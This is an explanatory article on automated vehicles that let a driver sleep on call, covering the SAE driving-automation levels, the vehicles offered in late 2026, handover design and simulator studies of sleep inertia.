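# Automated driving with a sleeping driver on call, and why it is seen as a temporary stage

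## What does it mean for a driver to sleep while the vehicle drives?

Some designs for automated driving let the driver sleep. The system drives within set limits and wakes the driver when it meets something it cannot handle or nears the end of the roads it can drive. Developers have pursued the idea mainly for long-distance trucks and for private cars on motorways, and most treat it as a step towards vehicles with no driver.

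On an imaginary overnight freight run, a driver leaves the depot at nine in the evening and drives her truck for half an hour through the suburbs to the motorway. Once she has joined the traffic, she switches on the automated driving system, climbs into the bunk behind the seats and goes to sleep. For six hours the truck keeps its lane, overtakes slower vehicles and brakes when others cut in. An alarm wakes her some way before her exit. She returns to the seat, takes a while to wake up fully, and drives the last few kilometres to the warehouse herself.

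That is the trip when all goes to plan, but at two in the morning a sensor might fail or fog might come down, and the alarm would sound while she was deep asleep. She should sleep only if the truck can bring itself to a safe stop without her, in which case her sleeping would at worst delay the delivery.

### What the person must do when something goes wrong

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, is the standard reference for these levels. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014 and revised it in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization. The main change, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), was clearer wording on the difference between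 Levels 3 and 4, and that difference determines whether anyone aboard can sleep.

The summary chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, starts with the question of what the human in the driver's seat has to do. For sleep, it is enough to ask what that person must do when something goes wrong.

Trouble arises when a part of the system or the vehicle fails, or when the vehicle reaches the limit of its operational design domain, the engineers' term for the roads, speeds, weather and times for which the system was designed. One system might work only on motorways in fair weather, another only by day on a single route between a port and a distribution centre. The vehicle can reach that limit at an expected point, as with the truck's exit, or suddenly, as with the fog. A brief lapse in these conditions does not count as trouble. In an example from SAE International, a system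 uses its map and the vehicle ahead to drive through a short stretch of worn lane markings, and requests help only if the markings stay faint for longer.

The response to either kind of trouble is called the "fallback". It ends either with a person driving on or with a minimal risk stop, in which the vehicle is stable and stationary because it cannot or should not continue. The levels differ in who must carry out the fallback.

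| Level | What the system does | What the person must do when something goes wrong | Can the person sleep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | At most, steering or speed | Notice it and deal with it at once | No |
| 2 | Steering and speed together | Notice it, with or without a warning, and deal with it at once | No |
| 3 | All the driving, within its operating conditions | Take over promptly when asked, or when a fault is obvious | No |
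| 4 | All the driving and the fallback, within its operating conditions | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | All the driving and the fallback, wherever a person could drive | Nothing | Yes |

At Level 2 the person is still the driver, though this is easy to miss because the car can seem to drive itself for an hour at a time. The driver must watch for hazards that the system cannot recognise. A driver who stops watching is still responsible for this, so sleeping at Level 2 is misuse, however smoothly the car runs.

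### Why a sleeper cannot be fallback-ready

At Level 3 the system watches the road and the person may look away. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user", someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive to a handover request (a "request to intervene" in the standard) and to any obvious failure of the vehicle. Being receptive doesn't require watching. The standard compares it to noticing a fire alarm when it rings, without having kept an eye on it beforehand.

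Under the definition, a sleeping driver is not receptive, even if a loud enough signal would wake them as a fire alarm does. Receptivity is "an aspect of consciousness", the ability to turn one's attention to a stimulus reliably and appropriately. An alarm will wake most sleepers, but some will wake late or confused, and a Level 3 system need only keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. That is enough time to put down a phone, but hardly enough to wake up, work out where the truck is and steer it round a crash.

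Not every fault sets off an alarm. In one of the standard's examples, a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic while a Level 3 system is driving. The user should feel the car pull to the left and move it onto the shoulder, even if the system hasn't asked for help. A sleeping user might not feel the pull until it was too late.

The SAE taxonomy also addresses sleep explicitly. A Level 3 user who has "improperly fallen asleep" remains the fallback-ready user, although no longer receptive. The car also remains Level 3, because the level depends on the manufacturer's design, which still relies on a user who is effectively absent. As a last resort, some vehicles have a separate function that brakes to a halt in the lane and switches on the hazard lights. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over if the shoulder is clear. Neither feature makes it safe to sleep, since a Level 3 system cannot guarantee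 a minimal risk stop in every case. SAE International rejects calling the more capable Level 3 systems "partial" Level 4.

### Sleeping on call at Level 4

A Level 4 system carries out the fallback itself. The standard gives an example close to the truck journey, in which a driver using a Level 4 motorway system does not take over when the motorway ends, for instance because she is asleep. The vehicle then makes a minimal risk stop. The driver has not misused the system by sleeping. While the system is on, SAE International counts the person in the driver's seat as a passenger, like someone riding in a campus shuttle. She becomes a driver again when she switches the system off to leave the motorway.

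The vehicle may still sound an alert before the exit. J3016 reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3, where safety depends on the driver's response, so the term does not apply to this alert. A half-awake driver would hardly notice the distinction, and "handover request" covers both signals. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, explains that at Level 3 you must drive when prompted to keep the trip safe, while at Level 4 you must do so to reach your destination.

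The phrase "supervised while asleep" contradicts itself, because supervising in J3016 means watching what the system does and correcting it, and a sleeping driver can do neither. Supervision in this sense is the driver's job only at Levels 1 and 2. A sleeping driver can at most be on call, like a doctor asleep in a hospital duty room. The doctor can sleep because the ward staff can manage until she arrives, but the driver can sleep only if the truck can operate safely both until she takes over and if she never does.

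J3016 has no category for a driver who sleeps on call. One of its drafters insisted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the person in the seat must be a fallback-ready user, a passenger or still driving, with nothing in between. Under that scheme the driver asleep in the bunk is a passenger, but the haulier still needs her to get up before the load can reach the warehouse. The disputes about her legal duties, rest and pay start from this conflict between her classification and her job.

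The sleeping driver also differs from a safety observer, an employee who rides in an automated vehicle to watch it and intervene if needed. An observer has to stay awake, even in a truck intended for Level 4. The truck counts as Level 4 during road tests because the level is based on what its makers intend it to do, but nobody can yet rely on it to drive while they sleep.

A Level 4 label also doesn't limit how often the system can call on the driver, which matters to a sleeper as much as the level does. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, gives the extreme case of a system that pulls over every kilometre and expects a driver to be ready to resume, which could still qualify as Level 4. At motorway speed, that would allow less than a minute of sleep at a time.

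Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop on a hard shoulder, at a rest area or in its current lane, all of which SAE International accepts as minimal risk conditions. In rare cases, such as the loss of both main and backup power, even a Level 4 system may be unable to perform the fallback, leaving only an emergency stop on the spot. A driver who wakes up and asks to take over may also have to wait, because a Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until the vehicle is out of a tight bend. A Level 3 system should hand over as soon as the user asks.

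Manufacturers assign the levels to their own systems. J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary that imposes no requirements, and it states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level. "Level 4" describes what the manufacturer intends the system to do. Evidence that the system does it and the legal right to sleep must both come from elsewhere.

### What was on sale or in service in late 2026

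In early December 2026 no car on public sale with a steering wheel appeared to permit its driver to sleep on the move.

Mass-market automated driving systems are Level 2. One of them, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle most of a journey, but the driver must stay attentive and is fully responsible. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million on 3 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). He also told shareholders that the company was "very close" to letting people fall asleep in the car and wake up at their destination. The version that Tesla released in China that week requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

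Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla had promised in October to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in 2027. Tesla's dates deserve caution, since Musk forecast in 2019 that there would be more than a million robotaxis by the following year (Mint, *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers*). Some owners have slept at the wheel anyway, against the system's rules.

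Level 3 is much less widely deployed, and its use in Europe seems to be declining. When Mercedes-Benz brought its Drive Pilot to California and Nevada, the system worked only on approved freeways, in heavy traffic, by day, in clear weather and below 40 mph. Drivers could play games or watch videos but could not nap, and a camera checked that they were ready to take over, according to Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*.

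Early in 2026, etn.se's *Mercedes utmanar Teslas självkörning*, a Swedish report that drew on German newspapers, reported that Mercedes was about to drop the option because too few customers were buying it and keeping the approved roads up to date cost too much. The option's top speed in Germany was 95 km/h, but drivers wanted 120. According to Auto.cz's *Nebaví vás řídit, ale chcete vlastnit auto?*, BMW has replaced Level 3 on its 7 Series with "Level 2+", a marketing label that J3016 expressly rejects.

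Level 4 automation is in service mainly in robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in 11 US cities, according to Mint's *Tesla's $29,990 Cybercab orders open for select buyers*, and Tesla runs a smaller service in Texas and Florida. Riders can fall asleep without affecting the driving because they are not expected to take over. These vehicles have no driver, and some trips have nobody aboard.

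Tesla is now extending that arrangement to private owners. Its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, drives only in areas that Tesla supports. The company opened orders to "select customers" on 13 November 2026, at $29,990 plus $299 a month. Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that on 3 December Musk spoke of selling "a few" that month and admitted that the software individual owners need was unfinished. The US road safety regulator is investigating how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls.

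An owner asleep in a Cybercab would fit J3016's description of a passenger, which makes the Cybercab the closest thing to a publicly sold vehicle that a person could sleep in while it drives. The main conditions of ownership listed in Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* (2026) neither permit nor forbid sleeping. The owner could not be on call, because the touchscreen controls only move the car short distances at about 2 mph and are not for use on public roads.

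The private car closest to the truck journey is the Robocar from Tensor, an American start-up. Its steering wheel folds away while the system drives and returns when the owner wants to drive. Understanding AI's *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving* describes a prototype that was not yet street-legal in the United States, with a launch planned for the United Arab Emirates in 2026 and American sales a year later. In August, Darth Sahara's *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (2026) still gave 2026 as the year of the first deliveries. No delivery had been reported by early December. Mercedes plans to offer Level 4 between 2028 and 2030.

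## How does a vehicle hand over to someone who is asleep?

While the driver on the imaginary overnight run sleeps, the truck has to monitor her and the road, and keep estimating how long she would need to take over. The handover is still a design, and researchers have tested parts of it, mostly in driving simulators. A finished product might arrange the steps differently.

### Before the driver lies down

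Before the system offers the driver sleep, it has to check that the route stays within the conditions it is designed for. It needs the map for exits, the road authority's notices for roadworks, and the forecast for fog, snow and storms. If all six hours of motorway pass, it can offer all six, but if fog is forecast on the route at two in the morning, it can offer only the hours before then. It also has to find stopping places along the way with room for an articulated truck. Weather and traffic change overnight, so the system must repeat the check for as long as she sleeps.

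The driver should know before she falls asleep where and how the automated stretch will end. *The Potential of Napping in Automated Driving* (2026), a survey by researchers at the Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences and the carmaker Audi, recommends that the vehicle announce this at the start so that users can prepare for it and enter their preferences.

She then switches the system on. It should engage only if the sensors, steering, brakes and their backups all work. The confirmation that it is on has to be unmistakable, because a truck with a Level 4 system may well have Level 2 assistance too, and if she lay down with only that running, nobody would be watching the road.

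A truck driver has a bunk, but a car driver has to sleep in the driver's seat, which must protect them in a crash while they are reclined. Research on such seats is at an early stage. *Identification of Preferred Relaxation and Sleeping Postures in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Schäffer, Kosejian and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on interviews with six experts and a trial with two people. Fraunhofer IAO's *Sleep quality and comfort in an automated vehicle* describes a comparison of a reclined seat with an almost flat one in a car parked in a garage. A test in a parked car can show whether a seat is comfortable, but not how well people sleep in it while the car brakes and changes lanes.

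Lying down also lengthens the handover. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) points out that the several seconds distracted drivers need to take over in studies are not enough for a sleeping driver to adjust the seat, regain control and recover from sleep. A truck driver has to climb out of the bunk as well.

### Telling sleep from closed eyes

A sleeping driver needs more warning than one who is only resting. According to heise online's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, early results from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute for sensing and image analysis, suggest that a relaxed driver with closed eyes is ready to act after about ten seconds, while a sleeping driver needs at least two minutes.

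Present-day cameras can detect closed eyelids, but they cannot reliably distinguish a person resting her eyes from one drifting into deep sleep, because the two may look much the same from the dashboard. Today's Level 3 cars avoid the problem by sounding an alarm as soon as the eyes close. The way someone steers is another common clue to drowsiness, but it is unavailable when the vehicle steers itself.

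Wörle, Weller and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting sleep in drivers during highly automated driving*, looked for signs of sleep in muscle activity, skin conductance, breathing and heart signals. They recorded these from 21 people in a simulator, awake and asleep. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to establish who was asleep. Skin conductance and heart signals showed promise for separating sleep from wakefulness, but few drivers would want to attach electrodes every time they sleep.

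The German research project Salsa (Smart, Adaptive and Learnable Systems for All) is training an AI model to distinguish sleep from rest by small differences in posture and movement. Volunteers relax or sleep in Fraunhofer IOSB's simulator while sensors like those in production cars track their posture and an EEG records their brain activity. The researchers use the EEG to label each stretch of the recording as sleep or rest, then train the model on the labelled sensor data. In a production vehicle, the model would have to rely on the interior cameras alone, without an EEG.

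According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *SALSA*, the project covers cars and trucks and runs from July 2024 to June 2027, and its partners include Audi, Porsche and the truck maker MAN. heise online reports that the German economics ministry has provided around 10 million euros.

A trained model will still sometimes mistake a sleeping driver for a resting one, and she may then get ten seconds of warning when she needs two minutes. The opposite mistake is less serious, because it gives a resting driver more warning than she needs. Until the error rates are very low, it would be safer to treat anyone with closed eyes as asleep.

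Besides recognising sleep, the vehicle has to recognise when a driver who has woken is fit to drive, because this takes time. In *A Model of Driver Readiness After Sleep*, Hild, Lerch and Diederichs (2026) propose four states: ready to drive, relaxing, sleeping, and affected by sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. They also suggest times for the transitions between these states. A driver with sleep inertia may be sitting upright with her eyes open, so a camera system that checks only for those signs would classify her as ready too soon.

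### Which problems can wait for a sleeper

While the truck is moving, a sleeping driver can deal only with problems that the system can predict well in advance. A motorway exit is on the map, a storm may be in the forecast for hours, and the road authority may have registered roadworks weeks earlier. The system gets little or no warning of debris on the road or a sensor failure.

The difference comes down to distance, which is speed multiplied by time. At 90 km/h a truck covers 25 metres every second.

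| Time | Distance at 90 km/h | What the time represents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25 × 10 = 250 m | The usual Level 3 warning |
| 30 s | 25 × 30 = 750 m | A hurried takeover by a sleeper |
| 2 min | 25 × 120 = 3 km | The least a sleeper needs in order to act safely, on the early Salsa results |
| 3.5 min | 25 × 210 = 5.25 km | A slow takeover by a sleeper with no time pressure |

The 30-second row is slightly generous, because *Take-Over Requests after Waking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier simulator work in which sleepers who had up to a minute took about 25 seconds to take over. The last row comes from *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025), in which nine people could nap in a simulator over 33 drives and were under no time pressure. They took 1.5 minutes on average, and about 3.5 minutes at most, to switch off the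 automation after the alarm. These times don't measure how well they drove afterwards.

If a truck travelling at 90 km/h detects a strip of burst tyre in its lane 250 metres ahead, it will reach the tyre in ten seconds. Even detecting the tyre a kilometre away would give the driver only 40 seconds, and she might still be climbing out of her bunk. The truck can stop in time, though. With firm but not emergency braking, at 2.5 m/s², it stops in ten seconds and 125 metres. The system must therefore brake or steer round the tyre itself. A sensor failure is harder to handle because it may come without warning, and the truck must then stop using the sensors that still work.

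If there are roadworks 40 km ahead, the vehicle has nearly 27 minutes before it reaches them, which is enough time to wake the driver, let her recover and, if she is not fit to drive, find a rest area.

Whether an event is foreseeable or sudden depends on what information reaches the truck. Roadworks are foreseeable if they are on the map, but not if a crew set them up an hour ago and nobody has updated the map. A crash 10 km ahead gives less than seven minutes' warning even if the traffic service reports it at once, so the system may have to start looking for a stopping place while it wakes the driver.

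Slowing down gives the driver more time. In 3.5 minutes, a truck travels 3.5 km at 60 km/h, compared with 5.25 km at 90 km/h. But an unusually slow truck at night is a hazard to the traffic behind it, which limits how much it can slow down.

Once the truck has stopped safely, a sudden problem such as a blocked lane is no longer urgent. The driver has time to wake up properly, look at the blockage and decide how to get past it.

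### How and when to wake the driver

The Würzburg and Audi researchers asked 280 people, most of them German, about sleeping in an automated car. Some imagined a 40-minute early-morning commute, others a six-hour overnight drive to a holiday. About 42.5% said they would sleep if they could. Those who would sleep on the commute expected to nap for 24 minutes on average. Those who would sleep on the holiday drive expected an average of 129 minutes, though half of them expected an hour or less. They may have doubted that a car would be comfortable enough for a whole night, or some may have misread the question.

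Participants who wanted an alarm before the automated stretch ended asked for an average of 7.7 minutes' warning, or about 11.5 km at 90 km/h. Half wanted five minutes or less, and answers ranged from one minute to 45. People imagining a holiday drive wanted two or three minutes more than commuters did.

These are guesses by people who have never taken over a car after sleeping in it. Participants who expected to be groggy for longer asked for more warning, but the researchers suspect that drivers underestimate how long the grogginess lasts. The researchers compare the answers with aviation guidelines, which recommend at least 20 minutes between waking and returning to a task, during which a truck would travel 30 km.

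The kind of alarm may also matter. On average, participants chose about two wake-up signals from a list that included music, an ordinary alarm tone, a simulated sunrise and a digital assistant. They wanted a more urgent alarm on the commute than on the holiday drive, and a more urgent one before stopping on the hard shoulder than before stopping in a rest area.

A shrill warning alone often either startles people or fails to wake them properly, according to heise online. The Salsa researchers prefer to combine seat vibration with selected sounds, which The Star's *Are you nodding off?* (2026) describes as a "gentle awakening". They report successful tests of a prototype. A system with several minutes to wake the driver could start gently and strengthen the signals if the driver did not respond.

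There is little evidence so far that a gentler wake-up signal leaves people more alert. In *Resync*, Colley, Wolf and colleagues (2021) had 45 people doze in virtual reality for 15 minutes, then roused them with either a chime or a light that brightened over five or 20 seconds. Participants then sorted numbers, counted objects and matched colours to words, and their performance did not differ between the signals. But only 14 had fallen asleep, and the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference, since the typical participant made no mistakes.

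Kim and colleagues, at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, tested urgent alerts, which a sleeper should never have to rely on. Their 31 participants, aged 18 to 30, sat in a moving simulator that imitated a Level 3 car. Each wore a sleep shade for 12 minutes and tried to sleep. A siren-like sound was their signal to take the shade off, five or ten seconds before the car reached roadworks. A spoken message, a picture with a few words, or both explained what was happening. The screen stayed blurred for about eight seconds to imitate bleary eyes, and the driver had to steer along a winding line of traffic cones.

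With ten seconds' warning, drivers on average strayed 0.56 metres from the centre of the path and hit 6.7 cones, compared with 0.83 metres and 9.1 cones with five seconds' warning. With five seconds, drivers who saw only the picture hit fewer cones than those who heard the spoken message, with or without the picture. The researchers attributed this to the spoken message taking five seconds to play, while the picture appeared at once.

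Reaction time was a poor guide to how well people drove. They switched off the automation after about four seconds whichever warning they had. Two participants noticed the alert but pressed the wrong button and never took over, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The study cannot show that ten seconds is enough for a sleeping driver. Drivers given ten seconds still hit several cones, and nobody knows whether any of them had slept. The researchers had planned to check this with EEG, but head movements spoiled the recordings. The results do support giving someone who has just opened her eyes ten seconds rather than five, and a brief message rather than a long one.

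### Checking that the driver is fit and handing over

After the alarm, the driver returns to her seat, or the seat returns to its driving position, and she fastens her belt. The vehicle can confirm that she is in place with her eyes open and her hands on the wheel, but it is harder to determine whether she is alert enough to drive. The Würzburg and Audi researchers know of no established standard for dealing with sleep inertia in vehicles.

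The vehicle could check whether a driver is fit to take over by giving a short reaction test on the dashboard, scored against the driver's own results when rested. Colley and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with a similar game, which participants felt had helped them after waking. However, a driver could pass the test and still be unfit to drive, because tapping a screen for a minute is much easier than judging a gap in traffic.

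The vehicle may also be able to speed up the driver's recovery from sleep. Survey participants favoured music, cold air, movement, water, caffeine and light. Music, air and light would be easy to build in, but researchers have not yet shown that they work in a moving vehicle. Colley and colleagues consider caffeine and face-washing unsuitable when the driver has to respond soon.

If the driver seems fit to drive, the system should hand over at a quiet moment, preferably on a straight stretch of road and not while a car is cutting in. She takes the wheel and confirms that she wants control. The system checks that she is steering, releases the controls and tells her clearly that she is driving. Lane-keeping and emergency braking could stay on for the first few kilometres as ordinary driver assistance.

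If the driver seems unfit to take over, the Würzburg and Audi researchers suggest that the vehicle encourage a safe stop instead of offering control. Many drivers would resist stopping, since 40.0% of answers across all the situations in the survey favoured carrying on, with an alarm early enough to take over on the move. The researchers therefore see it as a problem to keep people from taking control while they are still groggy. A Level 4 system may delay a handover, so it could drive for a few more minutes, but only while suitable road remains.

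The alarm must also sound early enough for the truck to stop if the driver isn't ready. Suppose the last rest area is 10 km before the truck's exit. Her recovery time must then end by the rest area, not the exit. To give her 7.7 minutes, the alarm has to sound about 21.5 km before the exit, more than 14 minutes ahead. With the 20 minutes that pilots get, it would have to sound 40 km before the exit.

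### Rest area or hard shoulder?

In a rest area the truck is away from fast traffic, and a driver who has not woken can go on sleeping. If she has woken, she can walk about, wash her face and leave when she feels ready. Getting there is harder for the system, because it has to find a free space, which may be scarce at night, and drive slowly among parked trucks and people on foot. A system built only for the motorway could not do that.

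A hard shoulder is often much closer, which makes it valuable after a sudden fault. But the truck then stands beside fast traffic, and a tired driver has to rejoin that traffic from a standstill. A loaded truck that accelerates at 0.5 m/s² needs 50 seconds and 625 metres to get back to 90 km/h. Some motorways have no hard shoulder, and roadworks can close it on others.

It is also legally unclear whether a vehicle may stop on a motorway's hard shoulder because its driver has overslept. German law allows a stop there only in an emergency such as a breakdown, and an overslept driver does not obviously qualify. However, the Würzburg and Audi researchers note that the transport ministry has named the shoulder as a possible stopping area for automated vehicles that reach their limits.

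All survey participants were asked about stopping in a rest area and on the shoulder, and were told to assume that stopping on the shoulder would be permitted. They were still less willing to stop there than in a rest area. Their preference matches the safety argument for planned stops. The system can plan every trip to end at a rest area and use the shoulder only when a fault leaves no better choice.

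### What remote assistance can do instead

A person in a control room could handle some of the problems that would otherwise wake the driver. SAE International's taxonomy distinguishes remote assistance, in which that person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which they steer and brake it. With remote assistance, the automated system still does all the driving.

Suppose the truck has stopped before a lane closure that does not match its map. A remote assistant can look through its cameras and approve a path around the cones, so the driver can stay asleep. The assistant can also pick another rest area, call a breakdown service, or phone the driver if she does not respond to the alarm.

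A remote assistant is no better able than the sleeper to deal with a tyre in the road ten seconds ahead, because the assistant would need time to open the connection and understand the scene. Remote driving also delays every movement of the wheel, and at 90 km/h the truck travels 12.5 metres during a half-second delay. Mobile coverage can fail too, so the truck must be able to stop safely without a connection.

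No one in a control room can wipe mud off a sensor, secure a loose load or set out a warning triangle. The driver also has to drive the last few kilometres to the warehouse if they lie outside the system's operating conditions, unless the haulier can arrange for remote driving or for another driver to meet the truck.

Remote assistants usually make economic sense only if each one looks after many vehicles. That works while problems are rare and scattered. If a storm stops fifty trucks on the same motorway within a few minutes, most will have to wait for an assistant, whereas a truck with a driver in the bunk has someone aboard who can be woken.

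## How well do people drive just after being woken?

An alarm can get a driver back into her seat within a few minutes, but she may still be unfit to drive. A few research groups, most of them in Germany, have tried to measure how sleep inertia affects driving. Some found serious errors and others found almost no effect. Their suggested waits before driving range from one to 15 minutes.

### What the alarm interrupts

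A typical night's sleep has four to six cycles of 90 to 120 minutes each. Each cycle passes through several stages, which researchers tell apart by their EEG patterns. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) summarises the stages and how groggy people tend to be on waking from each.

| Stage | Pattern on the EEG | Share of sleep | Sleep inertia on waking |
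|---|---|---|---|
| N1, light sleep | Theta waves, slower than those of relaxed wakefulness | 2–5% | Usually slight |
| N2, stable sleep | Short bursts of faster waves ("spindles") | 45–55% | Marked |
| N3, deep sleep | Mostly delta waves, the slowest | 13–23% | Strongest |
| REM sleep, with vivid dreams | Mixed and active, with rapid eye movements | 20–25% | Findings disagree |

By these figures, N2 and N3 together make up 58% to 78% of sleep, so an alarm at a random moment would probably wake the driver from one of them. Most deep sleep comes in the first cycles of the night. On the imaginary overnight run, the driver falls asleep at about ten and expects her alarm at around half past three. If fog stopped the truck at eleven, the alarm would therefore be more likely to wake her from deep sleep than the planned one would.

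Sleep inertia arises because the brain wakes gradually. An EEG taken just after waking still shows some of the slow waves of sleep, especially at the back of the head. Sleep inertia reduces people's speed on tasks more than their accuracy, whereas lack of sleep reduces accuracy more than speed. It can last up to half an hour and is worse in people who were already short of sleep.

The impairment is also worse after an alarm than after waking naturally. When people wake by themselves, their heart rate starts to rise before they are awake, but an alarm wakes them without this preparation. A driver on call will nearly always wake to an alarm.

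### The first ten minutes at the wheel

Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, compared how 31 people drove in a simulator when alert and after EEG-confirmed sleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, the drivers made more errors in taking over than when alert. Their lane keeping was "dramatically impaired" for the first three minutes and then recovered quickly. They also drove more slowly, and their speed was still less steady than usual when the measurement ended after ten minutes, so the experiment does not show when it would have settled.

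People who have just woken may drive more slowly on purpose. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2021), in *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, had 61 people drive for ten minutes when alert, when sleepy and after a nap. After the nap they kept their lane poorly at first and then improved, while sleepy drivers got worse the longer they drove. The researchers think that people slow down after waking to make up for their condition, which the sleepy drivers failed to do.

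Slowing down helps on a quiet motorway, but less when something happens suddenly. *Driving Characteristics when Autonomous Driving Change to Driver in Low Alertness* (Gokan, Yamaguchi and Hirose, 2018) describes a simulated trip in which drivers slept along the motorway and then drove by hand on a city road, where a pedestrian came out from a blind spot. The drivers were slow to brake and did not work the pedal properly, and the researchers concluded that people should drive only once fully awake. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the last few kilometres of the overnight run, where the driver leaves the motorway for ordinary streets.

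Time of day also affects how people drive after waking. In *Sleep in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024) tested ten morning people and ten evening people in a simulator at six in the morning and at nine in the evening. After an evening nap, participants took longer to take over, drove more slowly and felt worse than after a morning nap. The effects on mood and speed were stronger at the time of day that did not suit the person, particularly for morning people.

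These 20 drivers were no worse at keeping their lane or reacting after the nap than before it, when they were sleepy. The researchers suspect this was because the drivers took their time taking over and then drove slowly. Neither session took place at half past three in the morning, when the overnight driver would have to get up.

### Why the NASA nap does not suit drivers

Aviation already has a routine for sleeping on duty. The "NASA nap", named after the American space agency that studied it on long-haul crews, is a planned nap of up to 40 minutes during a flight. It is short so that pilots wake before reaching deep sleep, and they are advised to take 15 to 20 minutes to recover afterwards.

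Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, tested whether a time limit on naps would also protect drivers. On three evenings, 24 people aged 22 to 66 had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a simulator while the car drove. The researchers had told them to sleep no more than four hours the night before so they would fall asleep more easily.

The seat reclined to 45 degrees for the nap and came upright again for the handover. After a warning tone and a voice message, the driver had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel, or the car would stop. The takeover itself was easy, on a straight country road with no other traffic. The driver then had to drive through a town for five to ten minutes.

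People were slower to take over after longer naps, but they were no sleepier and made no more driving errors. Sleep stage predicted errors better than nap length did. Drivers made more errors when the alarm woke them from stable or deep sleep than when they were already awake, and errors increased with the share of deep sleep in the nap. Even people who woke from light sleep felt sleepier than those who were already awake.

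The comparison of nap lengths is not clear-cut, because the volunteers slept for only about 65% of the time they had. Someone with an hour to sleep may well have slept for less than 40 minutes. The alarm woke people from N1 on ten drives, from N2 on 34 and from deep sleep (N3) on only three, so the evidence about the last stage before waking is mostly about N2. On another 20 drives, people were already awake when the alarm went off.

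Even so, this evidence is enough to undermine the 40-minute limit. Deep sleep normally begins about half an hour after a person falls asleep, but it can start earlier in someone who is short of sleep. N2 starts earlier still, and drivers woken from it also made errors. Tomzig and colleagues conclude that the NASA nap is unsuitable for driving and that vehicles should monitor the driver's sleep stage instead of the time spent asleep. The limit would be useless for an overnight truck anyway, since the driver needs several hours of sleep.

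A pilot who has just woken can spend a quarter of an hour recovering because a colleague is flying the aircraft. In 2011, a first officer on an Air Canada flight instead returned to duty less than a minute after waking, and passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Investigators named sleep inertia as the main cause.

A driver who has to take control at once has no such colleague. But at Level 4, the automated system can take the colleague's place while suitable road remains, or stop somewhere safe. The wait after waking could therefore apply to driving even if the limit on the nap does not.

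### A racing heart and a sleepy brain

The 24 volunteers also wore EEG electrodes and a heart-rate sensor, and Tomzig and colleagues used the recordings to study what happens in the body when someone has to drive straight after sleep. They compared drives where the alarm woke the person from N2 or N3 sleep with drives where the person was already awake.

During the takeover, delta waves were nearly twice as strong after N2 or N3 sleep, at about 64 units of power against 35. By that measure, these drivers' brains were still partly asleep. But their heart rate was higher, averaging 104 beats a minute in the first half-minute of manual driving, against 91 for those who had been awake. Adjusted for individual differences, the gap was about ten beats. Beta waves, which usually accompany mental effort, were also stronger.

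When a volunteer's delta waves, a sign of sleepiness in the brain, were stronger than on their other drives, they also tended to have a faster heart rate and feel sleepier. Waking from light sleep had no significant effect on brain waves or heart rate.

The researchers call this an "arousal paradox" because some theories treat arousal as a single state, in which activity in the brain and body rises and falls together. They suspect that facing an urgent task while thinking slowly stresses the driver, so her body reacts as it would to a threat. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment had no comparison group of people who were woken but not asked to drive.

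Drivers were slowest to press the takeover button after light sleep, and the delay after stable or deep sleep was too small to be statistically significant. Stress might also explain this surprising result, since the groggiest drivers may have been in more of a hurry. Across the drives, people took 16.4 seconds on average to press the button, well within the 30-second limit. A manufacturer that looked only at takeover time would miss the errors drivers made afterwards.

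Brain waves don't fully show whether a driver is fit to drive. The differences in the EEG were no longer significant 30 seconds after the driver had taken over, but the researchers assume that sleep inertia lasted longer, because the same people made extra errors in a drive of several minutes. An EEG records only the outer layer of the brain, and deeper regions may take longer to wake.

### Why some nappers drove normally

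Two other simulator experiments found little or no effect on driving. In *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020), Hirsch and colleagues tested 44 people. Three groups took over driving one, seven or 15 minutes after waking, and a control group did not sleep. The groups did not differ significantly in lane keeping, lane changes, braking or mental workload.

The takeovers after one minute were successful but hectic, and the 15-minute wait made some drivers tired again. Hirsch and colleagues therefore recommended a wait of one to seven minutes. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 11 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

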